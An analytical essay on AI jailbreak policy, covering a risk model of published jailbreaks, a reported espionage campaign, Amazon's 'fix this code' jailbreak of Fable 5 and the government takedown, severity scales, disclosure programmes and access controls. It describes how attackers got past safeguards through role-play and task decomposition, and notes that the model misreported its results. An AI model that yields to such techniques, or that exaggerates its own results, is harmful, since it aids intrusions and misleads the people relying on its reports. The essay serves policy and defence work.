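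Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model. If jailbreaks are private and 1% of these people have one, 10 can use the restricted ability. If someone publishes a jailbreak and 60% of the 1,000 use it, the number rises to 600. The restriction has then largely failed, even though the model and its safeguards haven't changed. The table adds invented values for the other two factors.

| | Private jailbreaks | Published, slow response | Published, fast response |
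|---|---|---|---|
| People with a working jailbreak | 10 | 600 | 600 |
| Share not stopped in time | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| Chance that the help leads to harm | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Expected harmful events | 0.05 | 3 | 0.3 |

A response that stops 95% of people instead of 50% cuts the expected harm by 90%, but the expected harm is still six times as high as when the jailbreaks were private.

These failures tend to happen together. If each of the 1,000 people had to find their own jailbreak, and each had an independent 1% chance, the number who succeeded would nearly always be close to 10 and very rarely exceed 20. Suppose instead that nobody can find one alone, but there is a one in 60 chance that somebody publishes one, which 600 people then use. The average is still 10, but the safeguards hold against everyone 59 times out of 60 and fail against 600 people at once the other time. A company that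 has only seen its safeguards hold has little evidence about the case where they fail.

Defenders also benefit when many attackers use the same published jailbreak. The company can discover it more easily than a private one, and blocking it takes it away from everyone who copied it. Ten private jailbreaks may need ten separate fixes that the company doesn't know it has to make. A published jailbreak is therefore most dangerous between its publication and the fix, and the harm depends on how much attackers can do in that time.

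For biological weapons, a few days may not matter much if Anthropic is right that the work takes months. Cyberattacks can be much faster. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who used Claude to help break into companies and steal data. One of their attacks took hours from first access to the bulk theft of data. In another, the attackers went from a single stolen access token to control of the victim's whole cloud system in about three hours. The one-month response in Clymer and colleagues' example would come too late to stop these attacks, and even a fix within a day would be too late for some victims.

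H is the hardest value to estimate. Anthropic ran a trial in which people had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Plans by people who had only the internet scored 25% on average, and plans by people who also had Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%. But every plan contained mistakes serious enough to make it fail. The model clearly helped, but the score of a written plan is weak evidence of whether its author could have made a weapon.

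The model also leaves out how much harm each event would cause. Very few people may try to misuse biology, but one success could cause a pandemic, whereas most of the many people who would misuse hacking abilities would do limited damage. A restriction that lets ten people through may therefore be adequate for hacking but disastrous for biology. The Frontier Model Forum notes that companies have yet to settle how to compare an ability that helps one attacker cause enormous harm with one that helps many novices a little.

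### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers had got past a public model's safeguards and used it to break into real organisations. According to *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

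The attackers claimed to work for legitimate security firms and told Claude that it was helping to test defences. Their software split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. It kept track of the overall plan outside Claude, so Claude was never given the whole attack. The attackers combined role-play and decomposition, two of the oldest ways to jailbreak a model.

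Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, at a peak rate of several operations per second. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as moving from scouting a network to breaking into it. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

Anthropic detected the attackers in mid-September 2025 from the volume of their activity. It investigated for ten days, closing accounts as it found them and notifying victims. The company stopped the campaign, but only after some break-ins had succeeded. In the risk model, monitoring kept U below 100% but above zero.

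The campaign is good evidence that people with serious intentions will jailbreak a public model and that it can do much of their work. It is weaker evidence about how much Claude added to the attackers' abilities, because they mostly used ordinary open-source hacking tools, and a state-backed group could presumably have attacked some of the same targets without it. Claude's output also exaggerated its results, listing passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as secret discoveries, so the attackers had to check it. Nearly everything known about the campaign comes from Anthropic, which sees only what people do with its own models.

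The attackers also faced weaker safeguards than Fable 5 has. Even Claude Opus 4.6, a later model, had no classifiers that blocked hacking requests, according to Anthropic. The attackers were also not the novices on whom most companies base their thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum says safety frameworks generally don't consider how skilled and well-funded groups might use these models, although such groups may be able to do the most harm.

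In September 2026 Anthropic reported that every type of attacker it had investigated, including state groups, criminals and lone individuals, now used a similar method. All the hacking cases involved its less restricted Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and it found no malicious hacking with Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

We would expect this if the safeguards on Fable 5 worked, but the report covers only the model's first two months back online, up to August, and can include only misuse that Anthropic noticed. Attackers may also not have bothered with Fable 5 while a model that was easier to misuse was good enough. Some avoided the company's account rules by stealing other customers' API keys, the codes that identify a paying user's software. One attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks.

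### Does a narrow jailbreak give much away?

A sceptic could accept all this and still argue that most jailbreaks unlock only a small part of what a developer has restricted. An approved user of Mythos 5 can ask for anything related to hacking, for as long as they like, and get full-quality answers, while someone with a narrow jailbreak of Fable 5 has no comparable access.

The Amazon researchers' jailbreak of Fable 5 supports the sceptic. In one case they got the model to write code that demonstrated how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, and all of them could do it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest. So the jailbreak gave nobody an ability that Anthropic was keeping for approved users. The retrained classifier later blocked the technique more than 99% of the time.

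Anthropic has also built this reasoning into its defences. Its May 2025 measures for Claude Opus 4 covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic said they did not aim to stop non-universal jailbreaks. A technique that yields two correct answers is little use for building a weapon that requires dozens.

The conclusion needs qualifying in light of this objection. Restricting full access to a reserved ability depends on making broad, lasting jailbreaks difficult. A developer can tolerate many narrow jailbreaks, and has to, since, according to Anthropic, every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to them.

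But a narrow jailbreak can still matter if it supplies the one thing an attacker lacks. For example, a criminal who can already do nine of the ten steps in an attack needs the jailbreak to work only on the tenth. Some harmful acts also take very few steps, and a single unknown vulnerability in widely used software could be enough to carry one out.

Attackers can also combine small pieces of help from a model. In the espionage campaign, Claude carried out limited tasks that each looked harmless, and the attackers' own software turned the results into an attack. Judging the campaign by how much each prompt unlocked would have made it look trivial.

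Finally, many people can use a narrow jailbreak. In the risk model, narrowness lowers H, the chance that the help leads to harm, but doesn't lower the number of people who have the jailbreak. Suppose a narrow jailbreak is a tenth as likely to lead to harm as a universal one, so that H is 0.001. If 600 people use the narrow one and the company stops half of them, the expected number of harmful events is 600 × 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.3, compared with 0.05 for ten people with private universal jailbreaks.

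## How serious is a given jailbreak, and who decides?

Anthropic considered Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 minor, while the US government treated it as a threat to national security. Nobody had an agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is, and the two sides had less than a day to argue about it before the government acted.

### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. It had told the government about the planned release several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On Thursday evening Amazon called administration officials to share its researchers' report. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Kahn's *'Fix this code'* (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy,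 spoke to the White House by phone.

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had money to lose. Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private. Kahn could not establish why Amazon had tested Fable 5's safeguards or when it first told Anthropic what it had found.

Officials spent hours on Friday trying unsuccessfully to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to Axios' source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unspecified "national security threat." The Commerce Department's written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no specifics either. It was the department's first use of export controls to restrict an AI model, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS. By about 10 p.m.,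 users had lost access to Fable 5.

Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export even if that person is in the United States. The order therefore covered citizens of allied countries, foreign customers living in America and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check nationality, so it blocked access for everyone.

Export controls were a poor fit for this problem. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal who knew the technique could have kept using it, while a British hospital's security team could not have used Fable 5 at all. The order also took Mythos 5 away from approved defenders, who already had permission to use it for hacking tasks without a jailbreak.

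### What the Amazon researchers did

The fullest public account of the Amazon report comes from Katie Moussouris, who heads Luta Security and built Microsoft's first bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws). Anthropic asked her to review the report. She says she was the only outside expert to read it, according to The Register's *Feds freaked over Fable 5 after simple 'fix this code' prompt*.

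In her description, quoted by Willison (2026), the researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and Opus open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to do a security review but produced patches when asked to fix the code. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that tested the patches.

A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so a patch can show an attacker where the flaw is. A script that tests a patch often tries to trigger the flaw, so it can also demonstrate an attack. The two sides could therefore agree on what Fable 5 had produced and still disagree about what it meant. Kahn reports that Moussouris called such work "the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defensive security". She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the contents of the report.

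### The case for the order and the case against

The letter gave no reasons, so the government's case comes mostly from what officials and their allies said elsewhere. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, argued that if Fable 5's guardrails fail, Mythos is exposed. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. By that reasoning, it matters little that a weaker model can find the same flaws, because the weaker model gives nobody access to Mythos.

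Sacks's argument has some merit, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model and a small finding can be a sign of a large weakness. The researchers tested the technique on flaws they already knew about. This was sensible because they could check the answers, but it couldn't show whether the same request would also uncover flaws that only Mythos can find. Anthropic showed that weaker models could match the results, which proved that those particular answers gave attackers little, but the technique might still yield something worse.

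The obvious next step was to try the technique on tasks that only Mythos could do. That would probably have taken more than 90 minutes, but not weeks.

The government also complained about Anthropic's attitude. A source familiar with official thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated. This criticism is fair if the jailbreak was dangerous, but otherwise Anthropic was right to refuse to withdraw a product over it.

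Anthropic replied on the day of the order that it had seen only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It argued that a narrow jailbreak should not be enough to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic said that applying that standard to every company would essentially halt the release of new frontier models, because all of them have such weaknesses. It did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this done through a process set out in law.

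About 100 security professionals, including Moussouris, signed an open letter asking the government to withdraw the order. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised it. Kahn quotes its argument that Mythos-class models are very good at finding flaws and writing exploits but "not uniquely good at these tasks". The letter also argued that taking the best tools from defenders was dangerous while Chinese models were improving rapidly. The signatories' opinion deserves weight because security staff would have to deal with the attacks, although they also wanted to regain access to their tools.

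Politics made the dispute harder to settle. The administration had a long-running quarrel with Anthropic over how the company's models could be used. An unnamed source told Axios that officials regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat". The source added that it hadn't helped that Chris Krebs, whom Trump had fired from a senior cybersecurity post, vouched for her analysis. Her politics have no bearing on what was in Amazon's report. But she was the only outside reader, and Anthropic had chosen her, so people who distrusted her had no other outside assessment to consult.

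### How Fable 5 came back

On June 26, the government allowed Mythos 5, the less restricted model, to return to a few US organisations that it and Anthropic both knew. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1.

Moussouris had predicted that the weakness "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt to fix it would make the model worse for defenders. She was half right, because Anthropic's new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but, as Anthropic admits, also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

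According to Anthropic, the government's own testers at CAISI tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The finding about the old safeguards is awkward for the government, which ordered Fable 5 offline while they were in place, but Anthropic was reporting on its own safeguards.

Anthropic's announcement does not describe any formal conditions for lifting the order. It does list commitments to the government, some of which continue earlier work:

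- Before a major release, government testers will get early access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them.
- Anthropic will notify officials of significant jailbreaks and let them test the fixes.
- It will give the government computing power for testing and research, and set up teams to work on shared priorities.
- It will work with the government and other companies on a voluntary security standard for the industry.

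Early access to the safeguards might have made the biggest difference in June. Anthropic says it had worked with the government on testing Fable 5 before the launch, but officials still treated Amazon's report as news. The report would have been easier to judge if officials and Anthropic had already agreed on which requests the classifiers were meant to stop and which they blocked only as a precaution.

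### Anthropic's draft scale

In July, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS), which it had been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale applies only to hacking, and assessors use it to score a jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | What it measures | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools or weaker models can do the same | It produces expert-level results or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
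| Breadth | How many different targets and tasks it works on | A single vulnerability | Many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted tester keeps it secret | It is already public |

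Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill at using language models, so a jailbreak can score high on one and low on the other. For example, a technique might need a specialist and dozens of retries, but eventually produce an attack program that few professional hackers could write.

A jailbreak's discoverability can change overnight without any change to the model. If a tester's secret technique appears on social media, its discoverability score goes from zero to the maximum.

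The sum of the four scores gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it, and describes the scale as logarithmic in spirit. That helps explain why it adds the scores. If each point stands for a several-fold increase in danger, then adding points multiplies the dangers, just as with logarithms:

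log(a × b × c × d) = log a + log b + log c + log d

On a logarithmic scale, however, zero doesn't mean "none", so a jailbreak that gave attackers nothing new could still score points for being broad, easy and well known. To prevent this, the draft assigns CJS-0 to any jailbreak with zero capability gain, without scoring the other factors.

Assessors may raise the level that the sum gives, but not lower it. Anthropic says they might raise it, for example, if the jailbreak produced something severe enough to require a response by itself, if it exploits something so basic to the model that a fix will take a long time, or if it is much more dangerous in combination with other known weaknesses.

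This is a good rule for a company that grades jailbreaks of its own models, because the company can't lower a bad result at the end. But it still chooses the four scores that are added up, which also takes judgement. A developer that wanted a low level would argue for a zero on capability gain, because that makes the other scores irrelevant.

Amazon's jailbreak is a good test of the scale. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in the report, the capability gain was zero and the jailbreak was CJS-0, even though the technique was simple and news sites had described it by June 15. An official who suspected that the technique could reach abilities unique to Mythos would have scored the first criterion higher. The two sides could still have disagreed, but only about whether the technique gets anything out of Fable 5 that people can't get elsewhere, which both could test.

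### The same answer at two different times

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a free logging component that a vast number of programs used. The flaw, which became public in December 2021, let attackers run their own code on other people's servers.

If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and used it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could, they would have had a way into much of the internet, and the jailbreak would have rated well above CJS-0. A jailbreak that produces the same answer today rates CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell and the attacker gains no new capability.

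The example is consistent with the rule against lowering a level, because that rule applies within a single assessment and the example compares assessments made at different times, with different tools available.

A jailbreak's severity therefore depends on what other developers have released. The developer of the most capable model will get the highest scores, because only its jailbreaks can give people abilities they can't get elsewhere, and those scores will fall as competitors catch up. In April, the easily jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro was about eight months behind the best models. If that gap is typical, a jailbreak rated critical when it is found might add little within a year. The score is a reasonable measure of what one more jailbreak adds, but it would be a bad measure of how safe the world is, since scores could fall across the industry simply because dangerous abilities had become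 easy to get.

Showing that another model can do the same is also harder than it looks. Finding a flaw is much easier when someone has already pointed to the right file, so both models must get the same help. A model may also recognise a public flaw from its training data instead of finding it by analysis. Whoever runs the comparison should publish what help each model got and whether the flaw was already public, because the severity level can depend entirely on these details.

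### What went wrong with scores for software flaws

Anthropic's scale borrows from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the software industry has used for nearly two decades to rate flaws from 0 to 10. A CVSS base score describes the flaw itself, mainly how easy it is to exploit and how much damage exploiting it would do. The Log4Shell flaw has had a base score of 10 since 2021, but a jailbreak that revealed it today would be rated CJS-0 on Anthropic's scale.

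CVSS gave vendors, security teams and regulators a common language. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that people then used it to decide what to repair first, which it does badly. A base score doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or whether the affected machine can be reached from the internet. The article cites research that found that choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. US federal agencies nevertheless set their repair deadlines by these scores for years, until the cybersecurity agency CISA replaced that approach with one that considers more of the circumstances.

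Other systems fill some of the gaps. One, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. According to an article in Resilient Cyber, it can let an organisation cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work CVSS would require. But EPSS doesn't account for how important the affected machine is to its owner. The article concludes that no single score is enough.

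Anthropic's draft avoids part of this problem because it compares a jailbreak with existing tools and accounts for how widely known it is. But none of the four criteria covers whether criminals are using the jailbreak. Anthropic does mention active use when it describes the most severe class. Its example is a jailbreak that is devastating power grids or banks, and a score is hardly needed once that is happening.

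Resilient Cyber also objects that the criteria leave out what the jailbroken model can reach. A technique that is a nuisance in a customer service chatbot is an emergency in an agent that can change a company's live systems. Each company would have to adjust for this itself, and Resilient Cyber expects that most won't, because most never did so with CVSS scores.

### Rival scales

CNAS proposed its own four criteria on June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline. Three of them roughly match Anthropic's.

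| What the scale should capture | Anthropic | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous the output is | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many requests it works on | Breadth | Universality |
| How many people can get or reproduce it | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| How much effort an attack takes | Ease of weaponisation | No separate criterion |
| Whether it lasts through long tasks | No separate criterion | Depth |

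Depth, meaning how long a jailbreak keeps working, would be a useful addition to Anthropic's criteria. A jailbreak may work for one reply but fail over a conversation, or work in conversation but fail when the model acts as an agent for hours. According to CNAS, testers at the UK AI Security Institute got a jailbreak of Fable 5 working in single exchanges within hours, but took days to extend it to long, multi-step tasks. Anthropic maintains that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Since the worst cyberattacks take many steps, a jailbreak that lasts for only one reply should rate much lower. Anthropic's criteria may capture some of this indirectly, because a technique that keeps failing takes more effort to use.

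CNAS also differs on who should score jailbreaks. It wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to collect reports, reproduce each jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and rate it. The government would then match its response to the rating, from requiring a fix to checking users' identities to cutting off public access. It could also strengthen the systems attackers were likely to target, which would help no matter which model the attackers used.

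In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes it as a CVSS-style system that rates jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These are close to Anthropic's first three criteria, so the industry seems to be converging on what to measure.

The Forum also brings in more companies. Its members in June were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to congressional testimony by its director, Meserole (2026). SpaceXAI, whose Grok 4.5 did worst in FAR.AI's comparison, was not a member, and neither was any Chinese developer, so the companies with the weakest safeguards may be the last to grade their jailbreaks.

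Even with a shared scale, companies still rate the severity of jailbreaks of their own models. Resilient Cyber compares this to software vendors running the system that rates their flaws, and would prefer an independent body such as OWASP, which is already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The article's author discloses being a founding member of that project. Its founding members also include people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so moving the work there would reduce the companies' influence but not remove it.

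### What governments and companies have agreed since June

An official told Axios in June that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration before release. Another person familiar with the matter called this "a de-facto licensing regime". Neither described a rule that a company could read in advance.

The White House announced a framework for evaluating the abilities of frontier models in August but decided not to release it publicly, according to *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Secrecy may stop attackers from learning what the government is worried about, but it also keeps outsiders from knowing whether officials treat different companies' jailbreaks alike.

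In October the White House and some leading companies issued a joint commitment on their responsibilities for frontier AI. It is voluntary and points towards self-regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls it a positive step in many ways but says it leaves other questions about governing these systems open. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies are also planning a standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027.

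So developers still rate the severity of jailbreaks of their own models, and the government can still overrule them without explaining how it decided. Anthropic has asked for legislation that applies equally to all frontier developers. This would benefit Anthropic, the only company named in the June order, but its competitors would also benefit from predictable rules.

### Reporting a jailbreak

People can grade a jailbreak only if they know about it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered researchers any concrete way to report one. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks. Both have an interest in better treatment for jailbreak researchers, but they also have more experience of the reporting process than most people.

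| Programme | Who can take part | Does it pay? | What can the researcher publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Researchers it accepts | Yes | Nothing without consent, even after a fix |
| OpenAI, for the same subjects | Researchers it accepts | Yes | Nothing without consent; the agreement covers all prompts, answers and findings |
| Anthropic, for hacking with Fable 5 | Anyone | No | The findings, after agreeing the timing with Anthropic |

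Anthropic launched the third programme when it restored Fable 5. Under it, researchers don't have to sign a non-disclosure agreement and may tell other developers whose models have the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic is more open about hacking than about weapons because of the pressure it came under in June, not because hacking is the greater danger. A better reason for some of the difference is that a leaked jailbreak for biological weapons could do more harm than one for routine hacking. That justifies keeping the prompt secret, but it doesn't justify forbidding researchers from ever mentioning that the jailbreak existed.

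Other companies make reporting harder. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. Google says that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, so it relies on the feedback tools in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools and found a thumbs-down button and a form for reporting illegal content. Neither had room to describe a technique or came with a promise of a response.

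In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to the email address SpaceXAI provides, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on making a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

Legal worries may explain some of the silence. A company that acknowledges a report creates a record that it knew about the danger, which could help someone who later sues it for negligence. Researchers have legal worries too, because trying to get harmful answers breaks the terms of use. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) found that many researchers don't report the flaws they discover, or tell only one developer when a flaw affects several. It proposed a standard report form and legal wording that companies could adopt to protect people who test in good faith.

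### Payment, secrecy and disputed grades

Paying for jailbreaks gives people a reason to report them instead of selling them to criminals, as Anthropic has argued. Companies make secrecy a condition of payment because people can use a jailbreak as soon as it is published, and a fix can take time.

Software security has the same problem and settled on a compromise in which a researcher reports a flaw, waits a few months while the company repairs it, and then publishes. The deadline gives the company a reason to hurry. The agreements for weapons jailbreaks set no deadline, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave think these agreements protect companies' reputations more than the public. They quote Moussouris asking why anyone would "ever sign an NDA for the privilege" of telling an organisation what is wrong with it. When OpenAI offered rewards for biology jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, many commenters on the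 programmers' forum Hacker News said much the same, and some skilled testers may be staying away.

The secrecy can also stop warnings from reaching other companies. If a jailbreak works on both Claude and ChatGPT, a researcher who reports it to Anthropic's programme for weapons-related jailbreaks may not be free to tell OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's members have an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but the Future of Life Institute (2025) found few details about how they use it. Amazon and Anthropic both belong to the Forum, but it isn't clear whether the agreement played any part in June, when Amazon took its findings to the White House.

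Companies have a reason to understate how serious a jailbreak is, because they like to announce that their models have withstood outside testing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that even FAR.AI, which has contacts at most of the major developers, finds that companies dispute its severity ratings, set their own timetable for repairs and don't guarantee to act. Researchers can also exaggerate, since a universal jailbreak attracts more attention than a minor one. SecurityWeek reported that Pliny announced a jailbreak of Fable 5 in June and Anthropic denied that it was a real one, and the public had no independent body to settle the dispute.

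Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to publish their grading criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals. If a company overruled the expert, its leadership would have to sign off, and the decision would count in published statistics. They would also limit secrecy to the prompts and harmful answers, so a researcher could describe the finding in general terms after a fix or a reasonable wait.

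For the longer term, they propose a clearing house, an independent organisation that would receive jailbreaks from anyone it had vetted and grade them. It would tell every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and set a deadline for the fix. Companies would fund rewards for the researchers, who could publish afterwards. Longpre and Appel had proposed a similar centre in 2025. The clearing house would be modelled on CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has done this for ordinary software since 1988.

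If such an organisation had existed in June, Amazon could have sent it the report, and the government and Anthropic would have received the same assessment from someone neither had picked. The government could still have overruled the assessment, but it would have been harder to dismiss the only outside expert as a partisan, or to shut down a model within a day without explaining why the assessment was wrong.

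A clearing house would have its own weaknesses. It would hold a collection of working jailbreaks that criminals and foreign intelligence services would like to steal. It would also get its money from companies, which could make it reluctant to offend them.

In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC. CERT/CC can then contact the developers, who don't have to respond.

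## Can access be restricted in ways that a jailbreak does not defeat?

Grading and reporting jailbreaks only makes sense if people will keep finding them. A developer could instead try to make jailbreaks useless by withholding the model from the public, giving the dangerous ability only to people it has vetted, or training the model so that it never learns that ability.

### Keeping a model unreleased

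Nobody can jailbreak a model they can't send text to. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to put Claude Mythos Preview on general release. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company feared the model would make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year.

Withholding a model from the public stops the public from jailbreaking it, even with universal jailbreaks or ones not yet invented. It doesn't stop a thief who copies the weights or an employee who misuses the model. It also deprives the public of the model's harmless uses, which make up most of its uses.

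The protection lasts only until somebody else releases an equally capable model. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2, 2026), Anthropic said it expected many other developers to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. It warned that those developers could release the models without safeguards against misuse.

A company can also change its mind about restricting access. In the same announcement, Anthropic said that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet developed. Seven days later it released Fable 5 to the public. The safeguards may have been nearly finished on June 2, but outsiders could not tell whether they had improved or Anthropic had lowered its standard.

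### Giving the ability only to approved users

Through Project Glasswing, announced on April 7, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview so that they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had a comparable model. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It chose these additions mainly for how much damage an attack on their code could do, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

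Everyone else has to apply for access. In October 2026, Anthropic divided its Cyber Verification Program for security professionals into three tiers, all of which include Mythos models (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

| Tier | What it permits | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating break-ins, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
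| Red Team Access | Authorised break-ins, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 | None, because Anthropic reviews each one with the US government |

An individual must show photo ID and may also have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number, and the higher tiers require evidence of the work itself. For example, a small testing firm with no public credentials must have been registered for at least a year, employ two testers with recognised certificates, and supply a recent contract, report or client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

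These checks are fairly good at showing who an applicant is and what they have done, but they can't show what the applicant will do with the model. For some requirements, such as background checks on staff, Anthropic asks the organisation to attest that it complies.

OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, also has separate tiers, called Blue and Red. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Individuals must pass a government ID check and the kind of "know your customer" check that banks use, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the company doesn't expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

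Approved-user programmes avoid the jailbreak problem only if the public can't use the same model. Mythos Preview met this condition in April, but the current version does not, because Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model.

For a few days in June 2026, only approved users had access to the model, because Commerce Secretary Lutnick let Mythos 5 return to trusted partners while Fable 5 stayed offline (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). During that time, the restriction on Mythos 5 no longer depended on Fable 5's classifiers, but the public could not use the model.

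### Stolen, shared and resold accounts

An attacker who can't trick the model can try to use someone else's access. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a handful of people in a private chat group gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. They guessed where the model was hosted from leaked information about Anthropic's past practices. Two weeks later they reportedly still had access.

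The group had not used the model for cyberattacks, and Anthropic found no evidence that the incident had affected its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. But the incident casts doubt on restricting access to a list of about 50 organisations. David Lindner, head of security at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at those organisations probably had access, and that a leak "was bound to happen". His further conclusion that China must already have broken in doesn't follow, because this group had an insider's help, though a state could presumably recruit an insider too.

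The chance of a leak grows with the number of users, just as the chance of a successful jailbreak grows with the number of attempts. Suppose each person with access has an independent one in a thousand chance of leaking it in a year. With 75 users, the limit for Red Team Access, the chance of at least one leak is about 7%. With 2,000 users it is 86%, and with 100,000 users the expected number is about 100 leaks a year. Limits on seats therefore protect each organisation much better than they protect the programme as a whole. Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools, and a programme large enough to serve them would almost certainly have leaks.

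A customer can deliberately leak access by selling it, passing strangers' requests through their own account so that the developer sees only the customer. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in cyberattacks carried out with AI. It explained that attackers were combining automated hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). The security company Rapid7 describes a criminal trade in stolen AI accounts and hijacked API keys, but calls the market volatile and full of hype, with some sellers merely repackaging public models at inflated prices.

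The NCSC's warning shows that attackers buy access to hosted models from middlemen. It doesn't show that they have bought approved accounts. They may not have needed to, since ordinary accounts and open-weight models were evidently good enough for the attacks the NCSC saw.

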